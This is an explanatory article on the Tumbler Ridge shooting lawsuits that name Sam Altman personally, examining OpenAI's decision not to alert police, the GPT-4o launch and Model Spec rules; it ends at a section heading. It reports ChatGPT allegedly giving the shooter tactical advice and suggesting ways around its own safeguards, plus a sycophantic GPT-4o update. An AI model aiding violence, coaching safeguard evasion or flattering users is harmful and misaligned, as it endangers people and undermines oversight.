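# Sam Altman as a personal defendant in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

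## The shooting and the lawsuits that name Altman

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Between April and September 2026, survivors, bereaved families, witnesses and the government of British Columbia filed 38 lawsuits in a federal court in California over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in the northeast of the province. All 38 lawsuits name both OpenAI and Altman, as an individual, as defendants. The plaintiffs' main grievance is that OpenAI found the shooter's ChatGPT account alarming enough to close eight months before the attack but never told the police. OpenAI agrees that this happened, but no court has decided whether it makes the company liable to the victims. Altman's liability is a separate question, because the plaintiffs have to show what he did himself.

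The suits are civil, so Altman could lose money or face court orders, but he could not be sent to prison. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiff believes happened, and the plaintiffs in these suits have not yet had to prove their allegations.

### The attack and the ChatGPT account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School and killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. Some summaries, including one by the plaintiffs' lawyers, place all eight of these killings at the school. The Government of British Columbia (2026) gives the number of wounded as 27, while WFTV reported 25. One of the wounded, 12-year-old Maya Gebala, survived with catastrophic injuries.

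In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account. According to the complaint filed for Gebala, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning." OpenAI staff reviewed the conversations, and the company deactivated the account. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had considered alerting the police. However, it did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge, and came forward only after the shooting.

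After OpenAI closed her account, Van Rootselaar opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the attack. The plaintiffs allege that she continued the same conversations there and that the company again did nothing.

The public has never seen what the shooter typed or how the chatbot replied. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked OpenAI for the records and the company refused. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how plain the warning was. They have only the phrase about gun violence, which comes from a complaint, and OpenAI's decision that the account was bad enough to ban.

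In April 2026 a local newspaper printed an open letter in which Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not flagged the account to law enforcement. OpenAI had already acknowledged that it had not done so. The letter does not show whether Altman knew of the account in June 2025 or had any part in what the company did about it.

### Seven suits in April

On April 29, 2026, about a week after the letter, the law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed the first seven California suits in the United States District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco. Five are on behalf of people who died and two are on behalf of injured survivors, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*. Each suit names OpenAI and Altman as defendants.

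The plaintiffs allege negligence, meaning carelessness that caused harm, and wrongful death, a claim that relatives bring when someone else's wrong has killed a family member. They also allege product liability, arguing that ChatGPT was defective, and claim that the defendants aided and abetted the shooting. Their last claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and deceptive business practices.

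The plaintiffs seek unspecified damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to overhaul its safety practices. According to The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026), the overhaul would include mandatory rules for referring users to the police. Altman could be ordered to pay damages, but the demand for an overhaul is aimed at OpenAI because only the company can run a referral system.

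OpenAI replied in general terms that it had a "zero tolerance" policy towards people who use its tools to help commit violence, and that it had strengthened its safeguards. In a blog post the day before the filings, it had said that it notifies law enforcement when conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

Gebala's case is filed under her initials as M.G. v. Altman, No. 3:26-cv-03704 (N.D. Cal.). Altman's name is in the title because her lawyers listed him first among the defendants, ahead of the OpenAI companies. The order has no legal effect, but it emphasizes Altman, which fits how the lead attorney, Jay Edelson, has talked about the litigation. He told an interviewer that decisions by OpenAI and Altman "have destroyed the town."

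### Thirty more in September

On September 2, 2026, 30 new plaintiffs sued in the same court, again naming OpenAI and Altman. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37. The April cases were about the people Van Rootselaar killed or wounded. The September plaintiffs are students, teachers and a principal who were at the school on the day of the shooting. Their Vancouver lawyer, John Rice, described them as eyewitnesses to murder and to the efforts to save lives.

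The plaintiffs want "historic compensatory and punitive damages," according to the lawyers' statement in paNOW's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Compensatory damages make up for a loss, and punitive damages are added to punish the defendant. The plaintiffs also seek measures to prevent another such attack, and all of OpenAI's internal documents on its decision not to inform the police. The documents may matter most for the claim against Altman personally, because they could show who took part in that decision.

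Most of the legal claims repeat those of April, but the plaintiffs now also allege who overruled the staff who had reviewed the account. They say that those staff wanted to call the RCMP and that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, stopped them. Deidre Rushlow, who teaches seventh grade at the school, alleges in her complaint that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that it was "ratified by Sam Altman," as quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). To ratify is to approve, with knowledge of the facts, something that another person has done or decided. Rushlow pleads this "on information and belief," which means she believes it to be true but does not know it at first hand.

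The September suits followed a failed attempt to settle out of court. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, and called its conduct inexcusable and disgraceful, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Eby's government was preparing its own case against the company, and his account does not establish why the talks failed.

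### The province's own suit

In July, British Columbia hired one law firm in Vancouver and another in California to pursue OpenAI "and its decision-makers." On the day of the thirty new suits, Sharma said in a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026) that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had made commitments to the town but had not yet followed them with meaningful action.

The province filed in the same San Francisco court on September 21, 2026. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that it sued both Altman and OpenAI, alleging negligence and an unsafe product. Its case centers on the same failure to call the police. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," its lawyers wrote. In the passages that Weichel quoted, they blame "management's decision" not to make that call, which accuses the company's leadership as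 a group, while a case against Altman personally needs something more specific.

The provincial government, an unusual plaintiff, seeks damages. Officials have said any proceeds would go to supporting the community, including the cost of a new school to replace the one whose demolition began over the summer. *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, published in the lawyer's newsletter kylaleelawyer when the province announced its plans in July, called the legal theory new and the obstacles real. Sharma says the suit runs parallel to the families' suits and that the two sets of lawyers are in close contact. She said the province was suing in the United States because OpenAI had made its decision there.

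### Suing the company, suing the man, and accusing someone without suing him

The law treats a corporation as a person that can be sued in its own name. Because a corporation can act only through people, courts hold it responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work. This makes OpenAI easier to hold liable than an individual. The plaintiffs don't need to know which employee decided against calling the RCMP, because that employee was acting on OpenAI's behalf. If they win against OpenAI, the company owes the money, not its executives or shareholders.

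The plaintiffs suing Altman as an individual are seeking a judgment that they could collect from his own property. He would owe the debt even if OpenAI or an insurer paid it for him. Under the rule of personal participation, a company officer is liable for a wrong that he directed, authorised or took part in, but not merely because of his position. The plaintiffs therefore need facts about what Altman himself knew, approved or ordered.

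The claims against Altman and OpenAI can therefore end differently. A judge could dismiss Altman and keep OpenAI in the case, or a jury could find OpenAI liable but not Altman. Altman is unlikely to be held liable without OpenAI, because whatever he did in running the company also counts as the company's act.

Gebala's family first sued in Vancouver in March, naming five OpenAI entities and no individuals as defendants, according to Western Standard. They later dropped that suit in favour of one in California, filed seven weeks after the first. The California suit concerns the same injuries, but it lists Altman as the first defendant and adds the claim that he shares the blame for them.

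The plaintiffs also accuse people they have not sued, and Lehane is the clearest case. The September plaintiffs give him a larger role in the decision than they give Altman, alleging that he or a subordinate made it and Altman approved it. Because Lehane is not a defendant, no judgment can be entered against him. If the plaintiffs proved all their allegations about him, OpenAI would have to pay the damages. They can still try to get his documents and testimony, as they could with any other witness.

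Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane.

It is a little odd to sue Altman, who allegedly approved the decision, and not Lehane, who allegedly made it. Lawyers leave people out of a complaint for many reasons, including thin evidence, and they can ask the court for permission to add a defendant later. But thin evidence would not obviously explain why Altman was sued and Lehane was not. Rushlow's complaint makes the allegations about both men in the same sentence, "on information and belief", so her lawyers do not claim there to know more about one than the other.

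### Where the litigation stands

OpenAI's first move in court was to ask the judge to send the cases to Canada, which it had done by September 2, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that by September 18 the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss, which ask the court to end a case, or part of it, before trial. If the judge grants these motions because British Columbia is the better place to hear the dispute, the California cases will end without a decision on whether OpenAI or Altman did anything wrong. The province sued three days after Weichel's report, so OpenAI would need to file a separate motion to dismiss that case.

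No ruling on the motions had been reported by early December 2026. As far as public reports show, all 38 suits were still pending, and Altman was a defendant in each.

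## The claim that Altman rushed GPT-4o to release

The plaintiffs accuse Altman himself of approving the decision not to call the police, and of rushing GPT-4o to release 21 months before the shooting. They describe the second act in more detail. In M.G. v. Altman, No. 3:26-cv-03704 (N.D. Cal.), paragraphs 16, 50 to 57, 126 and 137, Gebala's lawyers allege that Van Rootselaar used GPT-4o through ChatGPT, and that Altman brought the model's launch forward to May 13, 2024, to beat Google by a day, cut months of planned safety testing to about a week, and personally overruled staff who wanted more time. They also allege that OpenAI stopped telling the model to refuse talk of violence and told it to assume that users meant well.

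The public evidence about the launch comes mostly from two 2024 press reports that rely heavily on anonymous sources. Both describe OpenAI as being in a hurry, but neither shows Altman making the decisions that the plaintiffs attribute to him.

### The launch date

Google was due to open its annual developer conference on May 14, 2024. In *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported that OpenAI, knowing Google would announce new AI features there, scheduled GPT-4o's debut for the day before to take attention away from its rival. OpenAI denied this, saying that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

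If the unnamed sources are right, the plaintiffs are correct about the motive. It is less clear whether OpenAI moved the launch to an earlier date, because Kahn and colleagues report that the company chose a date with Google in mind but do not mention a later date that it abandoned.

The other report, a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the Sun Journal, attributes the May date to "OpenAI's leaders." Altman was the most senior of them and probably had a say in when the company launched its main product, but that is only a guess from his job title. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, presented GPT-4o to the public that day.

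### The week of testing

The short testing period is the best-supported part of the claim. The Sun Journal text says testers squeezed their evaluations into one week, while a source told Kahn and colleagues that testers had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. One unnamed person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

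Support for the "months" that Altman supposedly cut is harder to find. Neither report describes a plan to test GPT-4o for months. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to use a new testing protocol, which it called preparedness, so there was no obvious earlier launch to compare it with. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), published 11 months after GPT-4o came out, relayed a Financial Times report that the company used to allow months for safety tests and now allowed days. That report describes OpenAI's general practice.

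OpenAI designed the preparedness tests to detect catastrophic risks, which it defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The standard examples are help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Even if OpenAI had run the same tests for longer, it might have learned nothing about how ChatGPT would answer a teenager who talked about guns.

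The tests came closest to this in measuring persuasion, or how well the model can change people's minds or get them to act. A source told Kahn and colleagues that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's own limit. The company had rated the risk "medium" and promised not to release a model rated "high." OpenAI replied that the later, higher scores came from a flaw in the method. Even if the researcher was right, a persuasive chatbot is a different problem from one that responds badly to a user who already has violent ideas.

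OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process," though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and held back some multimedia features for further safety work. An anonymous member of the preparedness team, whose account was more favorable than those of the other insiders, said a week had been enough to finish the tests but that the timing was "squeezed."

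The same person said he had warned company leaders, including Murati, in April 2024 that time would be short. He said they agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

This makes it difficult to argue that OpenAI skipped safety testing altogether, but it doesn't settle whether the testing was adequate. Kahn and colleagues reported that the work was not completely finished or verified by launch day, although the preliminary assessment was that the model was safe. The preparedness team member said that afterwards, "We said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

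### Who refused more time

The most important allegation for Altman is that he overruled the staff who asked for more time, because that would mean he personally participated in the rushed launch.

The reporting points to Murati rather than Altman. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the safety staff pleaded with Murati, who had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the timing could not be changed. She may have said this because Altman had fixed the date and she had no power to move it, because she agreed with the date, or because the executives had settled on it together. Murati, who left OpenAI in September 2024, is the obvious person to ask.

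In the same article, a source said Altman insisted on a fast release of o1, largely to impress investors, over the objections of teams under Murati. OpenAI released o1 four months after GPT-4o. The plaintiffs could use this to argue that he tended to put speed first, but it is not evidence of what he did in May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Gebala's claim is about. Kahn and colleagues also reported that until Murati's departure, Altman had mostly left technical development to other executives and concentrated on fundraising, partnerships and public appearances.

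The other support for the claim comes from people who left OpenAI, some of whom gave their names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week, but he had been absent from the company since Altman returned from a brief dismissal in November 2023, so his departure is weak evidence about GPT-4o. Their team also had a separate grievance. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that the company never delivered the computing resources it had promised for work on the most dangerous kinds of AI. William Saunders, a former research engineer, complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February, before the tests in question.

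Altman replied to Leike publicly: "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." This is the nearest thing to an admission in his own words, and it is general. In two other ChatGPT cases, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) calls the reply "hollow assurances," while *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation Complaint* says in paragraph 8 that Altman "agreed" with the warning. Both complaints then say that OpenAI did not follow through and that Altman *instead* rushed GPT-4o to market. But Leike posted his criticism after GPT-4o was out, so Altman could not have broken that promise by launching it.

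Edelson PC, the firm behind the Tumbler Ridge suits, had already made this claim in a case brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* says that suit also alleged that Altman sped up the launch to beat Google and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Carrier's lawyers, who are from other firms, repeat the claim in paragraphs 8 and 15 of their complaint. They quote the employee who talked about the launch party, but they don't name anyone who saw Altman overrule the testers. The number of lawsuits containing the allegation is therefore a poor guide to its strength.

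### What OpenAI told the model about violence

The phrase "assume best intentions" comes from the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. The company published the first draft on May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The plaintiffs say the phrase reversed an earlier policy of refusing to engage with violence.

The earlier policy was narrower. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) reported on guidelines dated July 2022, under which ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for content that "promotes or glorifies violence." A user who confides that he wants to hurt someone is not necessarily asking for such content.

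OpenAI's new document, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), also kept refusals. Assuming best intentions is a default that gives way to firmer rules, including one that the model should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity." The examples under the best-intentions heading involve insider trading, sexual and racist content, and making a business competitor look bad, but none involves a threat of violence.

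The timing is also a problem for the plaintiffs. OpenAI wrote in the draft that it had not yet used the Spec in its current form, though it had based parts of it on documents already used in training. The phrase could have shaped GPT-4o at launch if it came from those documents, but OpenAI did not say which parts came from them.

The plaintiffs have better material in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version published on February 12, 2025, four months before OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account. By then the company said it was training its models to follow the Spec, although the models in use did not yet fully reflect it. The Spec says that when a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should typically assume the best and comply. It also says the model should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" to decide whether to refuse. Read literally, this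 applies even when the user's messages are worrying.

But the same passage requires the model to refuse once a user indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information to someone else. In OpenAI's example, the model can calculate the volume of a spherical bomb when asked, but should refuse if the user says he is building the bomb and needs to know how much explosive to buy.

In another example, which is close to this case, a user writes that he wants to shoot someone but makes no request. OpenAI's preferred reply suggests that he talk to someone he trusts or seek professional support, and offers further assistance. OpenAI rates a bare refusal as slightly worse and an offer to help him get a gun as a violation. The plaintiffs therefore have a point that OpenAI did not want the model to shut down every conversation about violence, but they go too far if they mean that OpenAI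 told it to treat a stated wish to shoot someone as harmless.

The February version also has a rule about preventing imminent harm, but its examples are about dangers to the user, such as a gas leak or an unstable scaffold. In one example, a user is frightened of a person lurking outside, and OpenAI labels a response "overstepping" because the model says it is contacting the police. The Spec did not make the model responsible for reporting dangerous users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) assigns that work to automated monitoring and human reviewers.

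OpenAI revised the Spec again on April 11, 2025, and that version was in force when the company's systems flagged the account. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still listed advice that "helps the user carry out a violent act" among the harms a model might cause by following instructions.

Without the chat logs, nobody outside the case can tell which of these provisions applied. If Van Rootselaar asked for help with a plan she had stated openly, the Spec required a refusal, and any help she got came from the model failing to follow it. The permissive wording would matter more if she was vague, but that would be in some tension with the plaintiffs' claim that the danger was plain enough to call the police. The plaintiffs can answer that a reviewer reading a whole account has more to go on than a model answering one message. OpenAI made much the same point the day before the April suits were filed,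 writing that a message can seem harmless on its own while a longer pattern is more concerning.

None of this shows that Altman had anything to do with the wording. OpenAI published the Spec as a company document, and its announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), does not mention him. Carrier's lawyers allege in paragraph 15 that he "personally directed" GPT-4o's design and safety policies, but they give no example there of an instruction he wrote or approved. As chief executive, he could presumably have blocked the document, but only drafts or testimony could show whether he worked on it.

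### GPT-4o after the launch

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after May 2024. Carrier's lawyers list updates in November 2024 and January 2025, and several more between April and July 2025. One of the April updates made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI withdrew that update within about a week. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec prohibited sycophancy, so the written rules are an unreliable guide to what ChatGPT did.

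By June 2025, Van Rootselaar was using a model that OpenAI had changed repeatedly since the hurried tests. The plaintiffs will have to connect a decision about launch week to the behavior of a later version, which is part of the separate legal question of what caused the shooting.

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the month of the shooting, under a plan it had announced in January. If Van Rootselaar's last conversations on her second account were with GPT-5, the way OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024 has little to do with them.

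## The claim that Altman took part in the decision not to call the police

OpenAI has not publicly named the people who decided in June 2025 to close Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account without telling the police. The plaintiffs say Altman was one of them, but their lawyers have described his role differently at different times. The main press report on the decision mentions only unnamed "leaders."

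### What OpenAI did in June 2025

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gives the fullest account of the decision not to call the police. It relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter and on a company spokeswoman. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and an automated review system flagged her messages. About a dozen OpenAI employees then debated what to do. Some took the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

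OpenAI gave a shorter version in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). It said that systems that scan for misuse, including use that might further violent activities, had detected the account, and that it had banned Van Rootselaar for violating its usage policy. The American magazine Mother Jones (2026), which interviewed people with knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations, reported that the company had confirmed the newspaper's sequence of events.

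The plaintiffs say the safety team, which OpenAI calls Intelligence and Investigations, concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the RCMP. The Wall Street Journal described a debate in which only some employees wanted to call. Both accounts could be true if the safety team agreed and the doubters worked elsewhere in the company. But if the safety team was split, the leaders were choosing between two views held by their own staff, and it is hard to say that anyone overruled the team.

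### Why OpenAI said the account fell short

The spokeswoman said OpenAI would have reported the account only if it showed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team found a "credible threat", but that doesn't establish that the threat was imminent. An employee could have thought the danger credible without seeing any sign that an attack was close, and Van Rootselaar did not attack anyone for another eight months.

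OpenAI also said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police do not always respond well to reports. He still thought AI companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm.

The best argument for calling the RCMP is that OpenAI's reviewers could see only what Van Rootselaar typed, while the local police knew some of her history. They had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had once taken guns away, which they later returned. (Authorities said she used different guns in the attack.) A report from OpenAI would have let the police consider her conversations together with that history. It is hard to know whether they would then have stopped her, since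 they already had other warning signs.

OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police after the shooting. In late February 2026 Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, wrote in an open letter that a user could now meet them without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. The company told Canadian officials that it would report the same account under the new criteria. This suggests that OpenAI thinks the account went unreported because of the old criteria, not because its staff misread the conversations.

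That matters for Altman because if he approved the rule that kept Van Rootselaar's account from the police, he could have helped cause the outcome without hearing of her. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators and the legal department, both of which report to him, work to define the standards for reporting. He did not say who makes the final decision on them. But the plaintiffs' main accusation is about the individual account, and to support it they need to connect Altman with what happened in June 2025.

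### Three versions of who decided

In paragraph 30 of M.G. v. Altman, filed in April, Maya Gebala's lawyers allege that "Altman and the company leaders" overruled the safety team. In paragraph 65, they say they do not yet know which leaders made the decision.

The two positions are hard to reconcile. The lawyers may mean that they know about Altman and are missing only the other names. Or they may have taken the word "leaders" from the newspaper and assumed that it included the chief executive. Paragraph 30 contains the phrase "credible and imminent," which is how the press had described OpenAI's threshold in February, so the lawyers were probably working at least partly from press coverage. That is a normal way to begin a lawsuit over events inside a private company, but the coverage available to them did not identify Altman as taking part in the decision.

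The earlier allegation was that Altman overruled the staff. By September, Rushlow, the teacher, was alleging that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. This gives Altman a smaller but more definite role. Nobody can ratify a decision he does not know about, so the plaintiffs would have to show that somebody told Altman about the account and what was in it.

The September plaintiffs base this claim on how they say OpenAI normally works. According to Bond, they allege that Lehane and Altman sign off on whether OpenAI reports a user to the police, and infer that the two men must have dealt with this account. They plead that conclusion on information and belief, and courts have rules for when such a belief is enough to keep a defendant in a case.

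The inference is reasonable if the routine existed. The routine would have left records of Altman's involvement in other cases, such as emails or approvals, and OpenAI would have had to make an exception to keep this account from him. Without the routine, little in the public reporting connects him with the decision.

OpenAI's published description of its procedure does not suggest that Altman was involved. In August 2025, two months after the ban, the company wrote that a small team of trained reviewers handled users who were planning to harm others and had authority to ban them. If human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI wrote, "we may refer it to law enforcement." The passage, which Mother Jones reprinted, does not mention approval by an executive. But "we" could mean anyone at the company, and its leaders had evidently made the final decision about Van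 Rootselaar, whatever the written procedure was.

British Columbia sued less than three weeks after Rushlow, and its lawyers returned to a claim similar to the April version. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, the province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. That account of the suit does not mention Lehane.

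The province's lawyers cite OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If they mean the February story, it does not support their claim about Altman. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees urged "leaders" to alert the police and that "OpenAI leaders" declined, but it did not mention Altman. The whistleblowers may have told the newspaper more at another time. If not, the province has a source for the claim that leaders rejected the advice of some staff, but is guessing that Altman was one of those leaders.

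The claim has some basis. Plaintiffs usually have to sue before they can see a company's internal records, and a chief executive is an obvious person to suspect when employees say that "leaders" made a decision. But if any of these lawyers had a witness who saw Altman make or approve the decision, they probably wouldn't keep changing their account of what he did.

### Lehane's alleged role and Kwon's reply

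Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is a veteran political strategist. The September plaintiffs allege that his team overrode the safety team to protect the company's image. Jay Edelson, their lead attorney, told Bond that Lehane was asking about "the political and public relations fallout" instead of what was safe for the community.

Kwon rejected nearly all of this. He denied that Lehane had any part in the "original referral decision" and said it was "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors play a role in such decisions.

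Kwon is chief strategy officer of a company that is being sued, so he has an interest in making this denial. But it is specific enough that the plaintiffs could disprove it with an organisation chart or a single message from Lehane about the account, so Kwon would be taking a considerable risk by inventing it. At least until the internal documents come out, his word is better evidence about Lehane than an allegation made on information and belief.

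If Kwon is right, Lehane did not make the decision, so Altman cannot have ratified it in the way the September version alleges. The plaintiffs added "someone in his chain of command" as an alternative, but Kwon's description of who reports to whom makes that less likely too.

None of this shows that Altman was uninvolved. Kwon complained of false claims about "individuals who were not involved in the process" and offered Lehane as "just one example." In the remarks that Bond quoted, he did not say whether Altman was another, or who had made the decision. Since the investigators and the lawyers both report to Kwon, the obvious next question is what Kwon did in June 2025 and whether he took the matter to Altman. The plaintiffs could replace Lehane with Kwon and keep the rest of their theory, but they would still need evidence that Altman took part in the decision.

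### The alleged motives

The plaintiffs allege that Altman had reasons to keep quiet about the account. They cite OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public and his brief removal as chief executive in November 2023.

The share offering is the easier of these motives to understand. A report to a foreign police force might have become news, and investors might have wondered how many other people were discussing violence with ChatGPT. But OpenAI also had an incentive to report, because a shooting by a user it had noticed and not reported would do far more damage than a phone call. The plaintiffs would also have to show that Altman was already thinking about the offering in June 2025. Even then, everyone who stood to gain from a sale of shares had the same motive, so it does little to distinguish him from the other leaders.

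His removal in 2023 is harder to connect with the decision 19 months later not to call the police. It might have made him more protective of his position or left fewer people at OpenAI willing to challenge him, but neither effect would help show whether he had heard of the account.

Two people outside the lawsuits, speaking anonymously to Mother Jones, also speculated about motive. A Canadian law enforcement source said the ban "looks to me like they were trying to limit their corporate risk." But a person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations said that, in his experience, the company's safety leaders take preventing harm very seriously. Neither is reported to have mentioned Altman.

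A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says that after learning of the attack late that month, it found a ChatGPT account it believed to be the suspect's and gave the information to the police. OpenAI was therefore willing to approach the police about a user, at least when he was already a suspect and they were already investigating. The case also hurts OpenAI, because by the time employees were arguing over Van Rootselaar, the company had known for weeks that an alleged campus gunman appeared to be one of its users. It is not known whether this influenced the leaders who decided against calling the RCMP.

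### What Altman has said

*Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) cover Altman's April letter of apology. In it, he conceded a fact that OpenAI had made public two months earlier. He also implied that he wished the company had acted differently, which goes a little further than the spokeswoman's February statement that the account had not met the criteria. But he could regret the result and still believe his staff had applied the old rule properly. By then the company had already announced that it would now handle the same account differently.

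In his letter, Altman apologized for what the company failed to do, but he did not say who made the decision, when he first learned of the account, or whether anyone had asked for his opinion. Gebala's family had already sued OpenAI in Vancouver when he wrote it, so he had good reason to be careful, and the omissions are weak evidence about his role. Whether the plaintiffs can use the letter in court depends on evidence law.

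The public record does not show whether Altman knew about Van Rootselaar in June 2025. The newspaper's sources did not place him in the discussion, and neither Kwon's statement nor the apology rules him out. ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, and no chief executive could follow every account that its systems flag. But a dozen employees do not argue over most flagged accounts, and few can reach the company's leaders with a request to call a foreign police force. Altman could plausibly have heard about this one at the time, or only after the shooting.

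### The order to release the conversations

OpenAI's reviewers had Van Rootselaar's messages, and the public may soon be able to read many of them. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered the release of the chat logs in the lawsuits. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives December 8 as the release date, so the official text was not yet available as of December 5.

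OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep the logs secret. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that in November the company asked for the logs to stay sealed while it sought to have the suits dismissed. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, the ongoing RCMP investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications.

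Corley found that the defendants had not "met their burden" of giving specific and compelling reasons. She noted that the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything and that the province opposed sealing. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the American statute applies to ChatGPT.

Corley allowed narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested, for conversations that include guidance on making explosives or other weapons. The two sides have 14 days to meet about a proposal for filing those passages under seal. But she refused to redact possible sexual content, because a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues." She ruled only on public access and did not decide whether OpenAI or Altman had done anything wrong.

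Until the release, the public has only two articles that Mother Jones published in the autumn. The September article, whose sources the magazine did not disclose, is more useful for understanding the referral decision. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI shut down one of Van Rootselaar's accounts because she had asked about mass killings at a real, well-known shopping mall. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. Corley later wrote that many of the communications were already publicly known through media coverage. This gives the magazine's reporting some support, though she is not reported to have vouched for any particular passage.

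If the report is accurate, the employees who wanted to call the police had stronger evidence than a vague interest in guns, because Van Rootselaar had named a real place. However, it was not the school she attacked, and the published accounts do not mention a date or any steps towards an attack on the mall. A reviewer could have read the messages as a plan or as a violent fantasy about a famous building, which is perhaps why a dozen people argued about them. It would have been easier for OpenAI's leaders to deny that the danger was imminent than that it was credible.

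The most shocking material in the September article comes from the account she opened afterwards, on which ChatGPT reportedly gave her tactical advice and suggested ways around its own safeguards. The leaders who made the referral decision cannot have seen these conversations, because they had not happened yet. The material bears on whether ChatGPT was a dangerous product and whether OpenAI should have noticed that she was back. When the logs come out, the dates will be important, because a reader who confuses the two accounts will think the June 2025 reviewers knew far more than they did.

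Even complete logs would contain only what Van Rootselaar and the chatbot wrote to each other. To find out whether anyone passed those messages on to Altman, the plaintiffs will need OpenAI's internal correspondence from June 2025 or testimony from the people who took part in the debate.

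## When a company officer is personally liable in California

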